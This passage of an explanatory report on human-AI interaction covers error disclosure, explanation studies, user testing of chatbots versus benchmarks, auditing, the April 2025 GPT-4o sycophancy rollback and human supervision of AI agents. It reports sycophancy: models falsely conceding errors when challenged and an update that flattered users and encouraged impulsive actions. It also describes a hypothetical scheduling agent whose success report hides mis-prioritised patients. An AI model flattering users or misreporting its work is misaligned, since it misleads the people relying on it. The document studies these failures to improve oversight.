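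3. The team decides which seams to show, to whom and for what purpose. Nadia needs to know about the loan limit so that she can challenge a refusal. She probably doesn't need to know about a mismatch that she can do nothing about.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people who build or use AI systems, in a design exercise based on realistic scenarios. It helped them foresee harms, trace the causes and think of ways users could act on the information. This is good evidence that people can find plausible seams, but it does not show that loan officers who see them catch more wrong refusals.

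A bank that knows about the outdated limit should fix it quickly, since it is a single number. Disclosure is still needed for other mismatches, because retraining and testing a model can take months and some mismatches are permanent, such as a model's lack of information about anything that happened after its training. A greater difficulty is that designers can reveal only the seams they have thought of. If nobody at the nurse's bank realised that the model treated unpaid leave as unemployment, no notice would have warned the loan officer. Finding such problems takes testing with the system's users.

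### Explaining moves in *Frogger*

After a system does something strange, users want to know why it did that particular thing. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built software that explains moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Its explanations, called *rationales*, justify a move in ordinary language as a human player might, but they do not reveal the computation behind the move.

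The researchers collected examples of people explaining their moves by having 60 people play a modified version of the game. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player said aloud why they had made it. Speech-recognition software transcribed the reasons, and players could correct the text during the game and in a replay afterwards. This produced more than 2,000 moves with spoken reasons.

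The researchers then trained a neural network of a type that was common in translation software. It received the state of the game as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. An encoder turned this input into numbers, and a decoder turned the numbers into an English sentence one word at a time, giving more weight to the parts of the game that mattered most for the next word.

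The researchers trained two versions. The *focused view* received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, which was enough for a game-playing program to play well. The *complete view* received the whole board. While training this version, they replaced about a fifth of the squares with dummy values to keep it from relying on coincidences.

The two versions explained the same moves differently. For one jump, the focused view produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The complete view produced a longer explanation, which said that the logs further up would not arrive in time and included a plan in case the frog's log drifted off the screen.

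In the first study, 128 people watched five short videos of moves, each with three rationales. One came from the software, and half the participants saw the focused view while half saw the complete view. Another was a player's reason picked at random from the collection. The third was the human reason three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Participants rated each rationale from 1 to 5 on how confident it made them in the frog's ability, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move and how much it helped them understand.

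The software's rationales scored well above the random ones on all four qualities and below the best human ones. The random rationales were easy to beat because many described things that were not in the video. The complete view received higher ratings than the focused view. People who saw the complete view also rated the best human rationales lower, so they were probably comparing the three rationales instead of judging each separately.

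Participants' comments suggest that they judged rationales by comparing them with their own reasoning. One asked whether these were the reasons they would have given, and rationales that passed this test seemed easier to understand. The projection theory would predict this, but the test only checks whether a rationale is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the system works.

The second study asked 65 new people to compare the two views directly. The paper reports 63 choices for each question.

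| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want if the robot had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

People gave different reasons for the last two choices. They wanted to find and fix the fault after a mistake, and to see the situation from the robot's perspective after a surprise. The minority who preferred the focused view after a mistake thought the problem would be easier to find one step at a time.

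The companion robot was imaginary, so no one had to repair it or decide whether to let it continue, and people's stated preferences can differ from what helps them. The three results are also almost identical. Participants may have preferred the fuller explanation whatever the situation, in which case the study gives little reason to think that failures need a different *kind* of explanation. The complete view was both longer and broader, so the study cannot show whether people liked its length or its breadth.

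The preferred explanations also may not describe what made the agent act. The game-playing program received only the squares near the frog, so Ehsan and Riedl expected the complete view to mention information the program never used. The moves in the videos came from human players, not an AI. One participant preferred the complete view after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning." But the reasoning came from a separate network trained to sound like *Frogger* players, so an engineer who tried to fix it could improve the explanations without changing how the agent plays.

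Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that more technical explanations may have to supplement rationales. They suggest using short rationales for routine moves and the complete view after failures and surprises. For a surprise that was not a mistake, a plausible reason may be enough to reassure the user, as long as it does not mislead her about the system. After a failure, a plausible reason is not enough, because people will use it to decide what to repair and when to trust the system again.

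### Helping users recover from a mistake

Users often want to correct a mistake before they want to understand it. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) condenses more than 150 published recommendations into 18 guidelines. Five concern what a system should do when it is wrong, and only one of those is about explanation. The table applies these five to a bird-identification app.

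| Guideline | Example |
|---|---|
| Make the system easy to call on when it has failed to act | The app misses a faint song, so the user marks that part of the recording and asks for an identification. |
| Make its suggestions easy to dismiss | She swipes away a wrong suggestion and carries on recording. |
| Make its mistakes easy to correct | She changes "sparrow" to "finch" without starting again. |
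| Have it do less when it is unsure what the user wants | The app asks which of two birds in the photo she means. |
| Make clear why it did what it did | The app shows which markings it matched. |

Two of the other guidelines are that designers should limit disruptive changes and tell users when the system's capabilities change. Following them would have helped the loan officer with the updated model.

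To test the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for cases where 20 popular AI products followed or broke them. The designers found examples across many kinds of product, and their feedback helped the researchers clarify the wording. The exercise showed that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in real software, but it did not test whether people make better decisions with products that follow them. The products also came before today's chatbots, which make some of this advice harder to follow. A user can easily change one word in a bird list, but a mistake in the second paragraph of a chatbot's report may have affected everything after it.

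All five guidelines are most useful when someone has noticed that something is wrong. When a mistake looks normal, the system itself has to warn users that its output may be wrong.

### Admitting doubt and admitting mistakes

A language model can express doubt before the user acts on its answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with the system less and were right more often. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The first-person wording reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

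Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both experiments used models that newer ones have replaced, but the method could work with any model whose internal confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

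A model's expressions of doubt help users find errors only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and expresses doubt about 25. If 15 of the wrong answers are among those 25, a user who checks only the doubtful answers will catch 15 of the 20 errors. If the model expresses doubt at random, the same amount of checking will catch about five. The user will also learn that the warnings mean little, and may stop reading them.

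When a model cannot estimate its own reliability, Ehsan and Riedl suggest breaking a question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily. If the teenager had asked ChatGPT to define each dimension of the framework and point to the page that introduced it, he could have looked for the "cultural" dimension and seen that it wasn't there. Ehsan and Riedl cite earlier work in which challenging a model with such questions helped users decide whether to trust its answer.

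*Trust repair* is the attempt to restore a person's trust after a failure. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues studied it in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010), in which 317 people read about a robot that made a mistake while providing a service. The mistake badly damaged their opinion of the robot and the service, but less so if the robot had warned of its limits beforehand or tried to make amends afterwards. People who wanted a friendly relationship with the service responded best to an apology, while those who mainly wanted the job done responded best to compensation.

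These are opinions about an imaginary failure, and improving a user's opinion of a system is not always good. If a chatbot invents a reference, apologises and wins back the user's full trust, she may accept the next invented reference too. A successful repair would restore her trust in what the chatbot does well and leave her wary of its references. Researchers could test this by showing people further answers, some right and some wrong, and measuring how often they accept each kind.

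A chatbot's apology is also poor evidence that it made a mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned their answers. Newer models may do this less, but a user who objects to an answer and receives an apology still can't tell whether she has found an error or talked the model out of a correct answer. An admission is more useful if it includes something she can check. For example, a chatbot that has summarised a paper could say, "The paper lists two dimensions, on page 3, and I added the third." She could then confirm the mistake, correct her notes and look for other additions in the summary.

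## Testing AI systems with users and finding their failures

Warnings and apologies deal with mistakes that have already reached a user, but developers try to find mistakes earlier. For language models, they usually begin with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A benchmark is quick to run and gives every model the same test. But because it supplies each question in full, it doesn't test how users decide what to tell the model or how they interpret its reply.

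### Medical advice from chatbots

Testing an AI system without its users can hide a large problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

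The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for help as they normally would at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a user.

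| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

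The drop from about 95% to under 35% may exaggerate the difference between models and users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours a model that names many conditions over participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The drop was smaller, from an average of 56.3% to under 44.2%, on the question where everyone had to choose a single course of action. This objection doesn't apply to the control group's lead over chatbot users, because both groups were people.

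Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in between 66% and 73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario, so users had probably left something out. Many users then failed to include the relevant condition in their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

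Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbots also made mistakes, such as focusing on an incidental detail like "Saudi Arabia" or giving a British user the Australian emergency number.

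Two users described a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to similar messages, but only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign. GPT-4o should have asked the first user about this, as a doctor would have.

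Scores on MedQA, the standard benchmark for medical knowledge, did not predict these results. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark on 236 of its medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In some scenarios, models scored above 80% on the benchmark while users scored below 20%.

The participants were not ill and worked from written scenarios. A real patient can feel where the pain is and might describe it better, though fear could make the description worse. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not assume that people using them will do better.

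### When benchmark questions become conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) looked for the same gap outside medicine. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and asked people recruited online to answer them by talking to a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

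Many benchmarks require a model to answer with a single letter. These scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried each question themselves. A company choosing between the two might therefore reasonably prefer Llama, the smaller model, if it is cheaper or can run on a phone.

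GPT-4o lost much of its lead because of how people asked their questions. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related question or left out a detail that the calculation needed. Across the study, only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly and accepts the answer.

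Users could also improve on a model. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. They sometimes got a better answer by asking differently or by spotting a mistake in Llama's reasoning. With GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes, people were more accurate than the model alone on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%.

In *ChatBench*, people who tried a question first and then used a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This result is more favourable to chatbots than Bean and colleagues', but the comparison was also easier. The control group in Bean and colleagues' medical study could search the web, while people answering MMLU questions alone in *ChatBench* were supposed to use only their own knowledge.

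Benchmark scores can mislead even before a user is involved, because researchers usually run benchmarks through an API (a direct software connection to the model) rather than through the chatbots people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that API scores also apply to those chatbots.

### Simulated users

Developers could test conversations much faster if software played the user. Most simulated users in system tests are language models instructed to act like a person.

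Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than real people did. Their choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

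The simulated patients' success in a scenario only weakly predicted how often people chose the right course of action, and did not predict whether they named a relevant condition. A developer who relied on simulated patients would overestimate the chatbot and might work on improving the wrong scenarios.

To make simulated users more realistic, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the real conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. Before this training, the simulated users made too few human mistakes. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for conversations with Llama.

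This improvement is real, but a simpler method came close. The accuracy of Llama's free-text answers, given without any user, already had a correlation of 0.61 with people's accuracy, so the trained simulator added very little. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.49. The researchers also tested the simulator with the same two chatbots and the same subjects it had learned from, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could predict how people will do with a new model, which is what a developer needs to know.

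### Six ways to look for failures

A score, even one from real users, shows how often something goes wrong but not always what or why. Developers have other methods for finding particular failures.

| Method | What it needs | What people do | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure checklist | A description of the planned product | Designers work through common kinds of error and plan a response to each | Foreseeable failures, before anyone builds a model | Failures that are not on the list |
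| Wizard of Oz | A mock-up, a script and a hidden operator | The operator makes planned mistakes while a participant uses the mock-up | Whether people notice a mistake and recover | How often the real model will make it |
| Think-aloud session | A working version and a few users | Users say what they are thinking while they carry out a task | The misunderstanding behind a user's mistake | Rare failures |
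| End-user audit | Access to many outputs and a tool for exploring them | Users look for outputs they consider wrong or harmful | Problems that experts did not think to test | Harms to groups who are not taking part |
| Everyday audit | A released product and a place to compare results | Members of the public test their suspicions and share what they find | Harms that appear in ordinary use | Problems that individuals cannot see |
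| Logs and incident reports | Records of real use | Staff review conversations and investigate complaints | Rare failures, and how often failures occur | Mistakes that nobody reports |

### Planning for failure before a model exists

For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, Hong, Fourney and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people who worked on language products at a large technology company. The researchers reported that teams often built no prototype or tested only ideal scenarios because they lacked tools and time.

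The researchers responded with an interactive checklist, which Microsoft offers as the *HAX Playbook*. A team answers a few questions about its planned product, and the tool lists likely failures and suggests ways to simulate them with little effort. In Hong and colleagues' evaluation, the tool showed promise in getting teams to plan for failures as well as successes, and gave designers, data scientists and engineers a common way to describe failures. The evaluation did not show that the finished products failed less often.

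Suppose a health service plans a chatbot that advises people whether to see a doctor. The team's checklist of possible failures might include a user who leaves out an important symptom. To test this, the team could run a Wizard of Oz session in which a hidden designer types the chatbot's replies and deliberately doesn't ask how a headache began. If most participants never mention that it was sudden, the team learns that the chatbot must ask. However, the designer may understand vague messages much better than a model would, so a smooth session is weak evidence that the finished chatbot will cope.

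Checklists can also draw on people outside technology companies. *AI Failure Cards*, by Tang, Zhi and colleagues, presents a method for learning how people in homeless services deal with AI failures and supporting their efforts.

### Watching a few users closely

Once the chatbot works, a think-aloud session can reveal why a conversation went wrong. Some participants in the medical experiment asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could tell them. Only the user can say whether she had already settled on stress or thought she should keep her questions short, because the transcript just records what she asked.

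A handful of participants is enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* participants is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight participants, a team has an 83% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in five, but only an 8% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. Participants may also behave differently because they have to think aloud, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected in their experiment with photographs of meals.

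### Audits by users and the public

In an algorithm audit, people query a system repeatedly and check its outputs for discrimination or other harm. Experts usually run these audits, but *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes how experts miss serious problems that users quickly notice after release. The experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, or may not foresee how people will use the system.

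*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training lead an audit, and tests it on Perspective API, widely used software that scores comments for toxicity. Without the tool, a user would need to rate thousands of comments to find every topic on which she disagrees with Perspective. With IndieLabel, she rates only a few, and the tool uses other people's ratings to predict how she would rate the rest. It then shows her where her predicted ratings differ most from Perspective's scores, so she can examine those comments and write a report.

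According to Stanford HAI, lay users found both problems that experts already knew about and biases that nobody had flagged. For example, participants objected that Perspective let veiled hate through and penalised slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed. The tool's predictions are probably least reliable for people whose views differ from those of most other raters, although an audit needs their input.

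Members of the public also audit systems uninvited. In *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), Shen and colleagues describe how people notice harmful behaviour while using a product, investigate it and draw attention to it. One case is the software Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. Users suspected it favoured white faces, so they posted tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which face the preview kept. Twitter's own tests before release had missed the problem.

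*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia et al., 2022) used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for failures in AI systems. What people looked for depended heavily on their own experience of bias, and they benefited from interpreting the results together.

Everyday audits worked for picture previews because anyone could post a picture and see the result. The nurse whose bank refused her a loan sees only her own refusal, so she cannot find out that the model treats other people's unpaid leave in the same way. Public audits can also mislead, since people are more likely to share a striking result than a failed attempt to reproduce it.

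Researchers have since tried to make user audits more organised. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system in which people investigate, discuss and report possible harms. In a three-week study, 45 users tried it on the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports on work with educators in Hawaiʻi to design auditing tools for their own community. Companies tend to recruit auditors through crowdworking platforms, whose workers may not know what would harm a particular community.

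### Logs and incident reports

After release, a developer can record what users type, what the system replies and which model version was used. Staff can then search for signs of failure, such as a user asking the same thing three times, and try to reproduce it. Incident reports can add what happened after the conversation ended. Similar reports helped the US road-safety regulator judge how often Teslas braked unexpectedly.

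Both sources depend on somebody noticing a problem. Google PAIR's *Errors + graceful failure*, a worksheet for design teams, defines "background" errors as cases where a system works incorrectly but neither the user nor the system registers an error. A person with a bleed on the brain might thank the chatbot for suggesting a dark room and close the chat, which would look like a success in the log. To find such mistakes, qualified staff have to check a random sample of conversations, including ones where the user seemed satisfied.

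### Flaws that ordinary tests do not reveal

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. Suppose one hospital's X-rays carry a printed tag, and most of its patients have arthritis. A model might learn to predict arthritis from the tag, do well on every test with X-rays from the same hospitals, and fail on X-rays from elsewhere. The tag is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it.

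Explanations are supposed to help people discover such cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do so when nobody has told the user what to look for. The researchers deliberately trained faulty models, for example by adding a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They confirmed each fault by adding the tag to other X-rays and calculating:

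spurious score = images that switch to "pre-puberty" when they carry the tag ÷ all images that the model placed in another class without it

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.10 for every cue tested.

In the user study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, judged models that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw a heatmap of the important parts of each picture, some saw how much the model relied on named concepts, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced it. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

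| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw named concepts clearly rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its rating from 4 to 3, so they made people somewhat more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound model a 3.

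Adebayo and colleagues' tests without participants help explain this. A heatmap of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag, so an engineer who examines only such X-rays is unlikely to notice the problem. When an X-ray had a tag, heatmaps tended to highlight it even if the model ignored it, which could lead her to reject a sound model. Heatmaps were also unreliable when the cue was a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

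*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious cue with explanations of models that do not. An engineer usually has only one model and no version without the cue to compare it with, so she may not see a difference that a calculation can detect.

Someone who already suspects the tag doesn't need an explanation to test that suspicion. She can add the tag to other X-rays and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did. Explanations would be most valuable for raising the suspicion in the first place, but they did poorly at this.

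### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o in several ways before releasing it, but had to withdraw it within days. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the responses also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

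Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

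OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a vague complaint, and began the release on Thursday 24 April. After two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

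The user ratings were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in an A/B test based on similar ratings. OpenAI's early explanation also includes several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused problems together.

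The software developer Simon Willison wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. This is fair in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A company that stopped every launch that felt off to testers might rarely release an improvement. The testers' unease would have been easier to act on if they had written down the conversations that bothered them, given the same prompts to the old and new versions, and counted how often each version praised a bad plan.

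OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

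The second change addresses this case most directly, because the company had already heard the warning but had no rule for what to do with it. The volunteers might help less if they enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did.

### Slow studies, changing models and rare failures

User studies take much longer than the time between model updates. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their results in February 2026. In contrast, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Researchers can keep using one fixed version of a model through an API, which makes their results easier to interpret, but the public may be using something else by the time they publish.

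Almost no study is large enough to find rare failures reliably. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. With the medical experiment's 1,800 chatbot conversations, researchers would have only about a one in six chance of seeing the failure even once. They would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback. If each user had one conversation a week, about 50,000 people would receive the dangerous advice every week.

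Testing can continue after release. *MonitrLLM* (2026) proposes a community-run system in which people contribute conversations from ordinary use and record what they wanted and whether they think they got it. This could gather far more conversations than an experiment, keep up with changing models and capture users' goals, which company logs usually lack. Communities could also analyse the results by their own ideas of success and failure.

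People's opinions of the outcome have the same weakness as OpenAI's user ratings. Someone who wanted reassurance about a headache and got it may record a success even if the advice was unsafe. For medical questions, the organisers could contact a random sample of contributors a few weeks later and ask whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor found.

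## People supervising AI agents

Reviews of past conversations find a system's mistakes after they happen. Someone who supervises an AI agent can prevent some mistakes, because she can see what the agent is about to do and stop it. But she has to judge a series of actions instead of one output.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In practice the errors are rarely independent. An agent may notice a failed step and repair it, but it may also build on an early mistake, and then every later step looks correct on its own.

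The record of what an agent did also becomes too long to read. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can include the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it selected, the settings it gave them and its exchanges with other modules. Many people supervise several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

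A doctor can usually choose when to look at a risk score, but an AI agent asks for approval whenever it reaches an action that requires permission, and its supervisor may be busy with something else. She then has to remember the goal, work out what has happened since she last looked and predict what will happen if she agrees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that software developers using the company's coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

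### One task from goal to final review

Suppose the receptionist at a dental clinic asks an agent to move Thursday's 30 appointments because the dentist will be away. She takes it for granted that patients in pain should be seen within a week, so she doesn't mention it. To state the goal well, she would need to know what the agent will assume about anything she leaves out, which she can't learn from an empty text box.

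A good agent might ask the user. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can ask only about gaps it detects, and the clinic's agent detects none.

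Suppose a receptionist asks an AI agent to reschedule patients' appointments. It proposes a plan: list the appointments, find suitable slots, message the patients and update the calendar. The plan doesn't define "suitable". *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that lets users edit the plan before the agent acts, so she could add "patients in pain first". The paper hypothesises that planning together brings in what the user knows about the task and makes the agent easier to supervise. The agent may still depart from an edited plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

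She then sees a permission request: "Allow the agent to run update_bookings?" She needs to know which patients this affects, whether they have agreed to the new times and whether she can undo it, but the request shows only the name of a command. If she has already approved twenty requests that looked the same, nothing in the next one alerts her that it moves a man with an abscess to next month.

While the agent works, she watches its progress, which *Magentic-UI* measures by counting completed steps of the plan. She can estimate from "3 of 4 steps complete" roughly how long she will have to wait, but a step counts as complete even if the agent has put every patient in the wrong order. "26 patients moved within a week, 4 moved to next month" would be more useful, because she could look at those four patients.

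She looks, finds the man with the abscess and presses stop. By now the agent has messaged 18 patients and changed the calendar for 12 of them. To recover, she needs to know which actions the agent has finished, which it has only started and which she can reverse. If the button only halts the agent, she has to work this out from the log. She also needs a way to correct the order of priority without starting again.

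When it finishes, the agent reports that it has moved all 30 appointments. She has to check whether that is true and whether each new time makes sense. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions, and showing related changes together so people can review them as a batch. For the clinic, this could be a single page listing each patient's old time, new time and the dentist's notes. She could read it in a few minutes and would see at once that the agent had moved a patient with "severe pain" to next month.

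### Bainbridge's ironies and the limits of attention

Supervising machines was difficult long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work left to operators when industrial processes are automated. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then expect those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

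Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and automation removes the practice. It also requires *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. An operator who has been running a process by hand already has this, but one who has only been watching may have to build it during an emergency. Because machines tend to hand over control when something unusual has happened, the operator may need more skill than usual despite having had little recent practice.

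Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the job by doing it manually, but their successors would not have that experience. Similarly, the receptionist may spot a bad booking because she has made bookings for years, while someone who had only approved the agent's bookings might miss it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

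Attention is a separate problem, because even a skilled person finds it hard to watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular jumps and report an occasional double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

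Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. When participants had other tasks to do at the same time, they caught fewer of the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. They monitored it well when that was their only task. People usually delegate a task to an agent because they have other things to do.

These experiments used simple signals, such as a double jump, which is obvious to anyone who is looking. Their error rates may not apply to permission requests, because a person can read a dangerous command attentively and still not understand it.

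### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared how doctors there performed without the AI before and after they had become used to it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

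In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients were different people, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors' total number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have acquired a habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to several months with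 or without AI and then test everyone without it.

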